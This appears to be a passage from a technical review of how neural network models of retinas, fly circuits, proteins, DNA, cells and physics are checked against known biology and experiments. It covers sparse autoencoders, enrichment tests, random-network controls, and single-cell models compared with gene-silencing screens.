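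The training images also mattered. Networks trained only on random flicker did not reproduce the omitted stimulus response and lacked the ON type that contributed to it. Networks trained on jittering still images could not distinguish a moving object from a moving background until the researchers retrained them on films of swimming fish. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation to natural* reports that, in primates, no type of model trained on random flicker or natural films accurately predicted responses to the other.

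### Models built on a wiring diagram

Giving a model the circuit's real connections also narrows the possibilities. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, in which one population of neurons, ePT, drives another, lPT. An automated search without wiring information found a model that largely missed this influence and relied on false connections within lPT. When the researchers specified which neurons in ePT connect to which in lPT, but not how strongly, the search recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and their relative strengths. They then pushed both models into an extreme state and let them relax. The model found with wiring information closely followed the true circuit, while the other oscillated in a way the true circuit did not.

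Connectomes are wiring diagrams of real neural circuits, made from electron microscope images. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built networks with the measured connections among 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways. The images did not show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong each synapse is, so the researchers adjusted these properties until the networks could detect motion in videos. Although they did not train the networks on recordings of neurons, the predicted activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

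As in the retina study, the evidence comes from parts whose activity the researchers did not fit. But here each model neuron corresponds to an identified cell type in advance, so nobody has to search thousands of units for the best match. The measured wiring also rules out many false connections between correlated neurons, because the model can use only connections that the fly has.

Circuits with the same wiring diagram can still have different dynamics. Suppose two identical neurons excite each other, and the connectome shows the connections but not their strength, g. If both start equally active, their activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − g), where τ is the time constant of either neuron alone. This is 2τ when g is 0.5 and 20τ when g is 0.95, so the second circuit holds a memory ten times as long as the first. Recording either neuron would reveal g, and so how both behave.

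Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describing the range of solutions that remain when the connections are known but the properties of individual neurons are not. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* summarises the theoretical work as showing that the connectome alone often fails to determine the dynamics, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Recording a few neurons can be enough when the circuit's activity follows a few shared patterns, but more are needed when neurons behave more independently.

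This need not conflict with the false attractor, which appeared because the researcher recorded only some of the neurons. A model with the full wiring diagram includes the unrecorded neurons and their connections, so it could attribute the slow activity at the end of the chain to the neurons further up.

### Whether a network can be a mechanistic model

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that some neural networks are mechanistic models of the brain. They build on Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables and dependencies correspond to those of the mechanism, and ask how exact the correspondence has to be. Two animals of the same species do not have matching sets of individual neurons, so neuroscientists already need some way to map one brain onto another. Cao and Yamins propose that researchers use the same principles to map a model onto a brain.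 They also require the model to be detailed enough to run on real stimuli.

The retina study uses much the same logic when it compares how well units match interneurons with how well interneurons match each other. The proposal also avoids the unreasonable demand that a model resemble one salamander's retina more closely than another salamander's retina does.

One objection is that these mappings usually compare activity, not causal relations. Two salamanders share a developmental programme, which is an independent reason to think that similar activity in their retinas has similar causes. A trained network and a retina do not share one. The neuron fitted to the end of the chain could closely match the recorded neuron's activity yet have a self-connection that the real neuron lacks.

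Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that studies of higher visual areas matched network units to weighted combinations of neurons, a flexible mapping that makes it hard to draw conclusions about individual cells. They avoided this by comparing single units with single interneurons, but their model's connections still differ from the retina's. Their units can both excite and inhibit, whereas most retinal cells do only one or the other. Signals in the model must also pass through the second layer, although real bipolar cells contact ganglion cells directly.

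*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models trained on the current and voltage of a single simulated neuron. The researchers asked whether the models had recovered the neuron's hidden variables and the rules by which those variables change. The paper's subtitle is "State Recovery Does Not Certify Mechanism", meaning that a model can recover the variables without recovering the rules. The researchers limit their conclusions to the models they tested, but the same distinction applies to models of the retina, where a unit can match a cell's activity through a different mechanism.

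The objection is a good reason not to accept matching activity as proof of a shared mechanism, but it does not show that neural networks cannot be mechanistic models. Researchers could keep Cao and Yamins's standard and extend it to interventions by testing whether silencing a unit changes the network's output in the same way that silencing the matching cell changes the retina's output.

### Stimulating and silencing neurons

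Some researchers have begun to run tests of this kind. Qian and colleagues describe work by O'Shea, Duncker and others, who used light to disturb neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. Models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict the response, but models whose connections could produce only a few patterns of activity captured how quickly the cortex returned to its usual range. Disturbing the neurons therefore helped researchers choose between mechanisms, although many different circuits still satisfy the successful restriction.

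In 2024 Amit Vinograd and colleagues tested the line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus more directly, using light to activate selected neurons in mice that were watching other mice fight. Stimulating neurons that contributed to the proposed attractor produced activity that built up with each pulse and then persisted. When they pushed activity away from the attractor, it quickly returned. This is much better evidence than a high line attractor score, because the model predicted different results for the two kinds of stimulation. It may not rule out every chain, since stimulating neurons early in a long chain could also have lasting effects. Qian and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how precisely an experimenter must target the neurons to tell a chain from a line attractor.

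Researchers can also use stimulation to build a model, not just to test a finished one. In 2025 Amin Nejatbakhsh and Yixin Wang proposed *interventional state space models*, which represent stimulation as an outside change to the circuit. They found that these models predicted responses better than ordinary models in recordings from mice and monkeys during stimulation. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear dynamics, gives conditions for identifiability, and applies it to recordings from inside the human brain.

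*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes stimulating a fly's neurons with light at random times and using the connectome as a guide to which effects are likely. Because the timing is random, unrecorded neurons cannot influence when the light switches on. At the end of the chain, for example, random pushes to the recorded neuron would be unrelated to the slow signal arriving from further up. Averaged over many pushes, the extra activity would fade with time constant τ, giving the correct self-connection of zero even though the researcher had recorded only one neuron. The researchers tested their estimation method in simulations based on the connectome. Measuring how strongly the neurons influence one another in a living fly will require the stimulation experiments themselves.

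## Protein, DNA and physics models compared with established knowledge

Physiologists could compare the units of a retina model with recordings from real interneurons. Researchers who study protein or DNA models rarely have such recordings, but they have catalogues of the known functions of thousands of proteins and stretches of DNA. To check a feature, they most often collect the examples that activate it most strongly, label the feature by what those examples share, and test whether the examples overlap with a catalogue entry more than expected by chance.

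### Testing a feature against a catalogue

Suppose a catalogue covers 20 proteins, five of which bind DNA. A researcher ranks the proteins by how strongly they activate a feature, and the top four all bind DNA. An *enrichment test* calculates the probability that four proteins drawn at random would include at least as many that bind DNA. There are 4,845 ways to choose four proteins from 20, and five ways to choose four of the five that bind DNA. The probability, or p-value, is therefore 5/4,845, or about 0.001.

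The researcher would normally test the feature against every category in the catalogue. Suppose there are ten, and these four have the smallest p-values:

| Category | Proteins in the catalogue | Among the top four | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds DNA | 5 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Found in the nucleus | 7 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Contains a zinc finger | 4 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
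| Binds a metal ion | 5 | 3 | 0.032 | 0.020 |

Each of these would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 on its own. But a meaningless feature given ten independent tests would pass at least one up to 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which leaves only the first match. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank/number of tests. It accepts every match down to the last one within its limit, here the first three. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the accepted matches should be false on average. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 153 tests.

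Neither correction fixes the method's other weaknesses. The three accepted categories overlap, so passing the test doesn't establish which one the feature represents. If the top four proteins are close relatives, they amount to little more than one observation, and a single protein drawn at random has a one in four chance of binding DNA. Weak matches also get tiny p-values in large datasets. Suppose 10% of 100,000 sites belong to a category, and a feature is active at 1,000 sites, 140 of them in the category. The p-value is below 0.0001, even though 860 of the feature's sites are outside the category.

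### Binding sites and motifs in ESM-2

A stricter approach is to measure how well a feature predicts a category. Simon and Zou (2024) did this in *InterPLM* for ESM-2, a protein language model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids. They used a version with 8 million parameters and trained sparse autoencoders that turned the 320 units in each layer into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database, across 50,000 proteins. Each layer therefore has 4.4 million possible pairs, enough for about 220,000 to match by chance at an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.05.

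Simon and Zou scored each pair by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's domains (labelled regions of proteins) in which the feature is active at least once. To count as a match, a feature-concept pair had to score above 0.5 in one half of the proteins and again in the other half.

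They counted recall by domain because many features are narrower than the catalogue's labels. One feature is active at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 counted by amino acid and 1.0 counted by domain. Counting by domain seems fair to narrow features, but it is also lenient, because a feature that is active somewhere in every domain can pass even if almost two-thirds of its active positions are outside those domains.

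In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the network's own units. Much of that gap arises because there are 32 times as many features as units. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the units. The difference in range is more impressive, since the features covered up to 143 concepts, including binding sites and structural motifs, while the units covered only 15.

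Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. Many of the features they found each responded to a particular protein family. One was strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, but only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. A researcher who looked only at the examples that activated it most strongly might wrongly label it "helix".

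Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict protein properties from the features, then examined the features with the largest weights. For proteins found in the nucleus, these included features for nuclear localisation signals, short sequences that direct a protein into the nucleus. For secreted proteins, they included features for signal peptides, which direct a protein out of the cell. Both mechanisms were already known, but neither ESM-2 nor the autoencoder was trained on labels for them.

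Other heavily weighted features were less informative. In the middle layers, the probe for heat stability relied mostly on features for single amino acids, such as glutamine, which is scarcer in heat-stable proteins. In an early layer, the probe for disordered regions relied on a feature for the beginning of the protein. Many proteins are disordered there, but Adams and colleagues call the correlation spurious. The same procedure therefore found both causes and mere correlates, and telling them apart required earlier laboratory work.

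### The tree of life in Evo 2

Researchers have also compared features inside Evo 2, a DNA model the Arc Institute trained on genomes from all domains of life, with known biology. The *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that correspond to known genomic concepts in 100 bacterial genomes, many with very high F1 scores. One feature responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on its own set of genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. The label "prophage feature" is therefore roughly right, but the feature detects prophages less reliably than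 the label suggests.

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* compared the model with an evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The distance between two species on the tree depended on the number of mutations separating them in 120 marker genes. Similar DNA would produce similar activations in any model, so the researchers sampled random stretches of 4,000 letters, covering about 5% of each genome, instead of comparing matching genes. They averaged Evo 2's activations for each species, then fitted a projection of these averages into ten dimensions so that the angles between species would match their distances on the tree.

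The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.98 for the species used in the fitting, and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that the researchers held out. The second figure is the better guide because the projection has about 41,000 adjustable numbers, and a held-out branch has no close relatives among the species used to fit it.

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-day attempt to reproduce the result with 2,458 species. The two researchers found the same pattern, but it was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.504 even for the species used in the fitting. They suspect the main reason was their choice of species, since they used whatever was in three files of Evo 2's training data. Such a short project is weak evidence against the original figure, but it suggests that the figure depends on details of the method.

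It is also unclear whether Evo 2 represents ancestry. Averaging over random stretches removes the similarity between particular genes, but it leaves patterns that run through a whole genome, such as the proportion of the letters G and C. Related species tend to share these patterns. Goodfire found that a simple model could predict a species' position in the ten dimensions from how often each combination of up to four letters occurs in its genome, with a correlation of about 0.9. The researchers compare this to recognising an author by style.

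The evolutionary tree describes real ancestry, and Evo 2's internal arrangement of species probably matches it. But Evo 2 could produce that match by measuring DNA letter frequencies, without representing who descended from whom. Testing it on distantly related species that have evolved similar letter frequencies would help settle the question. If Evo 2 placed them close together, it would be tracking letter frequencies rather than ancestry.

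### Chromatin and images of cells

EpiBERT is a model that takes as input a DNA sequence and measurements of which parts of the DNA are open, meaning accessible to proteins. Such models learn mostly from cell lines grown in the laboratory, but people apply them to living tissue. In 2026, *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* examined whether EpiBERT distinguishes cell lines from tissue. The paper compared six matched conditions from blood, liver and lymph, and looked for features whose activity differed between the two.

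These features were 3.8 times as common in the late layers as in the early ones. Ablating them had a large effect on the model's predictions. Steering activations from one context towards the other closed 11.2% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, 4.5 times as much as a random change did.

The features also matched established biology. Liver features were enriched for HNF4A and FOXA2, regulators that help to define liver cells, and blood and lymph features were enriched for the regulators of those lineages. This match is less impressive than the ablation result because EpiBERT takes measurements of open DNA as input. DNA near HNF4A's binding sites tends to be open in liver cells, so a feature could capture the association directly from the input without representing what HNF4A does. Tissue also differs from a cell line in its mixture of cell types, and six conditions are too few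 to separate the effects of that difference from those of growing cells in a dish.

*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2025) applied a relative of the sparse autoencoder to vision models trained on microscope images of cells. The researchers first used images of control cells to rescale the activations, so that ordinary variation between cells would not dominate. The method then recovered concepts corresponding to cell types and particular genetic perturbations.

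A match between a feature and a perturbation is unusually informative because it compares the feature with a record of what the experimenters did to the cells. If a feature responds to cells in which they disrupted a certain gene, and those cells were otherwise treated like the controls, then disrupting the gene changed the cells' appearance. The match doesn't show the steps between the gene and the change.

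*Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* found individual features in the pathology model that closely tracked the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in images of diseased tissue. A model trained on everyday photographs had no such features, so the pathology model seems to have learned them from its training images.

### Two physics models

Physics models can be compared with known equations. In 2024 Ouail Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks' representations of these numbers formed a helix. Some components of the later activations resembled terms in the formulas that physicists use for binding energy, including the term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd.

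The even–odd pattern is a distinctive match, but other terms in the standard formula are harder to tell apart. One is proportional to the number of particles, A, and another to A^(2/3), because it depends on the surface area of the nucleus. Across nuclei with 20 to 250 particles, A and A^(2/3) have a correlation above 0.99. A component that closely follows one term will therefore follow the other almost as well, although the two have different physical causes and opposite effects on the binding energy.

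The fluid-dynamics model Walrus was a less clear-cut case. In 2026 Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers and obtained more than 20,000 features. They chose which features to examine using *enstrophy*, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, under several simulation settings.

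Some groups of features played similar roles across the settings, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond cleanly to the standard ways physicists break down a flow. Walrus also made systematic errors, predicting structures that were sometimes too spread out and sometimes too concentrated. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active.

The mismatch has at least three possible explanations. Walrus may calculate flows in a valid but unfamiliar way, it may rely on shortcuts that fail in some conditions, or the autoencoder may have divided up Walrus's activations badly. The errors make the first explanation less plausible but don't rule it out. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald leave open how to tell an informative difference from one that is merely effective.

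### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A feature can be interpretable even if it doesn't come from anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had another language model describe them, and measured how well the descriptions identified the words that activated each feature.

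In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions had similar scores, but in small models the random versions did worse. Giving every word a new random code each time it appeared lowered the scores to about chance.

Autoencoders may find interpretable features in random networks because these networks still process the same word in much the same way each time, so a rare word leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. An autoencoder can turn that trace into a feature with a clear and accurate label, although the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues found that most features of the random networks responded to one word or a few. Only the trained networks' features became more abstract in later layers.

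The protein results partly answer this concern. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated their analysis. The shuffled network had hundreds of features for individual amino acids, much like the single-word features in random language models, but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. So a match with a complex concept is better evidence of learning than a readable description, and researchers can test such a match by repeating the analysis on a shuffled network.

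A second control randomises the autoencoder and leaves the model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of autoencoders at random values, or let them change only slightly, and trained the rest on ordinary language models. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They were also about as good at changing one fact in a model without disturbing others, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

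One of the restrictions required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which is milder than it sounds. A direction that meets this requirement can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the starting one, and that is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. The results therefore show that the usual scores are poor at detecting learning, but not that learning is irrelevant.

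Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, the TopK design that Adams and colleagues used on ESM-2, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If the activations of biological models are similar, an autoencoder could reconstruct them well and still miss most of the rare processes they represent.

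Shuffling ESM-2's weights shows that the matched features depend on what ESM-2 learned, but not that the autoencoder has divided the activations into the parts that ESM-2 itself uses.

### What a match establishes

Like a successful probe, a match with a catalogue does not show that the model uses the information; that takes an intervention. For example, collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and Simon and Zou found features in ESM-2 that follow this pattern. They strengthened these features at a single glycine and hid the amino acid three positions along. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Strengthening features for glycine in general affected only the position where they made the change.

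ESM-2 uses a rule that predicts another glycine three places on, but the rule is an incomplete account of collagen. Collagen's three strands wind tightly around one another, and only glycine, the smallest amino acid, fits in the middle. Glycine recurs because of this packing, not because one glycine causes the next, and evolution has removed most sequences that break the pattern. Both ESM-2 studies cite earlier evidence that protein language models mainly store such sequence patterns and do not learn the underlying physics.

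Data from existing experiments can strengthen a causal claim about a feature. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used experiments that measure how each of many mutations affects a protein. When a mutation silenced a catalogued feature, such as one for an ATP binding site, at more positions, the protein tended to lose more function, although the researchers had not trained the features on these experiments. This is better evidence than overlap with a label, because the mutations are interventions on real proteins. But a damaging mutation may disturb many of ESM-2's features at once, so the trend alone does not show that losing the ATP site stopped the protein working.

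### Features with no match

Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of the features in InterPLM. Some of the rest could be discoveries, since protein databases are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 motifs in 2025, because finding them by experiment is slow. But an unmatched feature could also reflect a bias in the training data, or be a direction that another run of the autoencoder would not find.

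Adams and colleagues found that one of the features that best predicted whether a protein sits in a membrane was active mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine. They could not say why such runs would matter, but suggested that the pattern might reflect biased data, a limitation of ESM-2 or the autoencoder, or an undiscovered mechanism.

A consistent pattern in what activates a feature does not show which of these explanations is correct. Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated each of 1,200 features and asked it to describe what the proteins had in common. Claude then used the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the features, with a typical correlation of 0.72 with the true values. The descriptions captured something regular about the features, but that regularity can come from a bias in the training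 data as well as from real biology, such as a binding site.

Researchers have had more success with individual proteins that seem to lack a label. One InterPLM feature is active at a particular position in the Nudix box, a known motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, recorded a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. Simon and Zou confirmed a missing peptidase domain label in the same way. For a third feature, they proposed binding sites in enzymes that attach sugars, but said these would need further validation.

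Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search and proposed at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures. They checked whether the regions that activated a feature had similar three-dimensional shapes. ESM-2 learns from sequences alone, so comparing shapes is a more independent check than comparing sequences. It also suits labels that describe shape, but it would be weaker evidence about function, since proteins with similar shapes can do different jobs.

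These checks can add a protein to a known category, but establishing a new category takes an experiment, because no database has an entry to compare it with. For the alanine feature, a biologist could remove the run of alanines from a membrane protein and see whether the protein still reaches the membrane. If it doesn't, replacing the run with a different sequence of the same length would help show whether the alanines themselves matter or only the length of the run.

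## Single-cell models compared with gene-silencing experiments

A catalogue of known biology can show that a model's features have plausible labels, but it is a weak test of claims about cause and effect. For gene regulation, biologists have better evidence from experiments in which they silenced thousands of genes in human cells, one at a time, and recorded how the other genes responded. Researchers can use these existing records to check what a model has learned about which genes control which.

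### Geneformer, scGPT and the screens

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each of many cells. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on such counts, from about 30 million and 33 million cells respectively, to predict hidden parts of each cell's data. Geneformer takes a list of the cell's active genes, ranked by activity relative to each gene's typical level. scGPT takes the genes and their activity levels.

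Both models are transformers that contain *attention heads*. When a model updates its representation of one gene, each head gives every other gene a weight, which sets how much information that gene contributes. The developers of both models promoted these weights as a way to infer regulatory networks. If factor A switches on gene B, information about A helps to predict B, so a trained model might give the pair a high weight. But information about A would help just as much if a third gene regulated both A and B. Training on pooled cells does not meet the conditions of the theorems on recovering hidden causes, so nothing guarantees that the weights distinguish these two cases.

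The screens use *CRISPR interference* (CRISPRi), in which a protein binds near the start of a chosen gene and blocks the cell from copying the gene into RNA. Experimenters target different genes in different cells of one large culture, then sequence each cell's RNA along with a tag that identifies the gene targeted in that cell. In 2022 Joseph Replogle and colleagues published screens in K562 cells, a leukaemia line, and RPE1 cells, a non-cancerous line from the retina. The K562 data cover more than 640,000 cells and about 2,000 silenced genes. These screens run the same kind of loss-of-function test as the one for factor A, on a much larger scale but without the follow-up experiments.

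### Attention compared with gene variance

Ihor Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, tested the attention idea in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (February 2026). For each silenced gene, he ranked about 2,000 other genes by Geneformer's attention between them and the silenced gene. He then checked whether the genes that responded in the screen ranked near the top.

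His measure was the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen responding gene ranks above a randomly chosen gene that did not respond. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Suppose two responding genes have attention scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three unresponsive genes have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The responding gene ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

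Kendiukhov compared attention with plain correlation and with three measures of each gene on its own: its average activity, its variance, and how often its reading is zero.

| What the ranking uses | AUROC in K562 cells | AUROC in RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Variance alone | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All three gene-level measures | 0.895 | 0.942 |
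| All three gene-level measures plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Variance probably does so well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Silencing many different genes slows growth or causes stress, and genes involved in growth and stress also vary a lot among undisturbed cells. Suppose that silencing any gene changes the same 20 stress genes, plus five targets specific to the silenced gene. Variance might rank the 20 stress genes first and scatter the five targets at random among the rest. Each stress gene then beats every unresponsive gene, and each target beats half of them on average:

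AUROC = (20 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/25 = 0.90

A perfect map of the specific targets that ranked all other genes at random would score only (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.5)/25 = 0.60. Variance can therefore score higher than attention without containing any information about regulation, since it ranks the genes the same way whichever one the experimenters silenced. Its higher score does not show that attention is uninformative.

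More telling, attention added nothing to the gene-level measures. In the example, adding the perfect map would raise the score from 0.90 to 1. In the K562 data, silencing a gene changed about 56 others on average, so moving just one of these to the top of each ranking would have raised the AUROC by about 0.002. Adding attention changed it by −0.0004, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0. The result was much the same when Kendiukhov used nonlinear models or tested on genes left out of the fitting.

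In RPE1 cells, attention did better than correlation, but it again added practically nothing to the gene-level measures. Kendiukhov therefore attributes its advantage to being a better proxy for those measures, not to learned regulation. In a K562 screen that activated genes instead of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65. He also tried T cells and neurons, but each had only seven usable perturbations.

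### Removing the supposed regulatory heads

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their weights recovered entries in TRRUST, a curated database of transcription factors (proteins that control gene activity) and their targets. When he switched off the best 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads, the AUROC stayed between 0.701 and 0.704, not significantly different from the original 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He concludes that the supposed regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

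The design of the test may explain this result. Kendiukhov obtained the starting score of 0.704 from the attention weights in layer 13. If he used the same weights to measure the effect of ablation, switching off heads in a later layer could not change the score, because a transformer runs its layers in order. Switching off all the heads in layer 14 did not change the score at all, and the match with TRRUST was strongest in late layers. Random heads would include many from early layers, which can affect layer 13. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about whether Geneformer relies on the regulatory heads when it predicts hidden genes.

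Kendiukhov also acknowledges that he had no decisive positive control, meaning a case where the test recovers known regulatory links. When he compared several methods with reference databases using data from brain tissue, two programs designed to infer regulation scored 0.52 and 0.53, about the same as attention. Every method did badly, which may mean that the test itself is poor. The test did show some signs of sensitivity, since attention recovered the known targets of 7 of 18 transcription factors reliably better than chance.

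### Features that match biology but not the screen

Attention weights are only one part of a transformer, and the model could store information about gene regulation elsewhere. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (March 2026), Kendiukhov trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of every layer of both models. He labelled each feature by testing its 20 most strongly activating genes for enrichment in five databases. This matched 52% of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31% of scGPT's 24,527 to at least one database entry. One Geneformer feature responded most strongly to genes that drive cell division.

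He then tested whether Geneformer uses these features. He chose 50 well-labelled features in layer 11, ablated them one at a time, and compared the effect on the model's predictions for two groups of genes:

specificity = (average change for genes that match the feature's label) / (average change for all other genes)

The median score was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. So when Kendiukhov ablated a cell-division feature, for example, Geneformer's predictions generally changed more for cell-division genes than for other genes.

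Part of this effect is built into the test. A feature's label comes from the genes that activate it most, and ablation removes the feature only where it is active, so the largest changes are likely to fall on the genes that supplied the label. A fairer comparison would use other genes that activate the feature just as strongly but don't match its label. In scGPT the median was 0.98, which means no specificity. Kendiukhov suggests that this is because he gave every gene the same value instead of keeping the cells' real activity levels. The evidence that the labels are faithful to the model is therefore moderate for Geneformer and absent for scGPT.

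Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's features with gene-silencing data by running K562 cells from the screen through the model. He chose 100 silenced genes, 48 of them transcription factors listed in TRRUST. For 92 of the 100 genes, silencing changed at least one feature. But the changed features corresponded to the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%). He had set a goal of at least 30%.

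One possible reason was that K562 cells are too uniform for an autoencoder trained on them to find regulatory features. Kendiukhov trained new autoencoders on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells, and 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none of the original three did. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by chance alone, about two or three would pass each time, so these successes may not be real.

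A Geneformer feature can thus be accurately labeled "cell division" because it responds to cell-division genes and affects predictions about them. This does not show that a factor whose gene activates the feature controls those genes in the cell, because genes that are active at the same time would give the feature the same label, and the same effect when ablated, even if none of them controlled the others.

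The control changed the autoencoder but kept the rest of the test the same, so it does not justify Kendiukhov's inference that the weakness lies in Geneformer. Each silenced gene had only 20 cells and changed an average of 2.5 features, which is little to compare with an incomplete list of targets. The model also received RNA measurements from cells that had already responded to silencing. If the known targets did not stand out in those measurements, they could hardly stand out in features calculated from them. Running the same enrichment test on the raw measurements would show how many of the 48 factors could have passed. Without that comparison, the study leaves the regulatory interpretation of Geneformer's features unsupported but does not show that it is false.

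### Tracing links between features

In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (*Bioinformatics*, June 2026), Kendiukhov tested how features affect one another by ablating single features and recording the effect on features in later layers. He counted a link when the average effect was more than half its standard deviation and went in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. This gave 96,892 links across four combinations of model, cells and autoencoder. For most links, ablating the first feature weakened the second. Kendiukhov calls these links inhibitory, although they mean that the first feature normally supports the second.

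Some chains of links resemble textbook biology. One runs from a DNA-damage feature in an early layer to a cell-division feature in a late one, much as a cell detects damage and then stops dividing. But the order of the layers is only the order of calculation, and it could match the order of events in the cell by coincidence.

In about half of the Geneformer links from the K562 cells, the two features shared a database label. But Kendiukhov had started from unusually well-labelled features. When he started from randomly chosen ones, the share fell to 21–26%, still 2.5 to 3.1 times the chance level. In a follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), he traced all 4,065 active features in one layer and found that 8 of the 20 most connected had no label. A researcher who studies only labelled features could miss much of what the model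 does.

Kendiukhov turned the links into predictions about whether silencing one gene would raise or lower another. In the preprint of the circuit study, 56.4% of these predictions had the right direction, which he described as marginally better than chance. The published version makes an important correction. About 85% of the predictions were decreases, and so were more than half of the real responses, so the two would often agree by luck. If 56% of the real responses are decreases, for example, the expected agreement is

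0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44 = 0.54

After correction, the predictions beat chance by only 0.03 percentage points in K562 cells and 0.35 points in RPE1 cells. The strength of a link was also almost unrelated to the size of the real response.

Laboratories in the ENCODE project have mapped where many transcription factors attach to DNA. The factor–target pairs predicted from the links were about twice as likely as other pairs to appear in these maps. This is weak evidence that the factors control those genes, because the maps include 37.5% of all possible pairs and a factor can attach near a gene without controlling it. The same predictions matched TRRUST only 1.12 times as often as expected by chance.

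Kendiukhov interprets the models' failure to predict the effects of gene silencing as a sign that they learned co-expression. That may be right, but in his own results the strength of the links explained only 1% of the variation in how strongly the corresponding genes were correlated in the same cells. The links may reflect more complicated statistical patterns, or the structure of each network's calculations.

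### How far the two models agree

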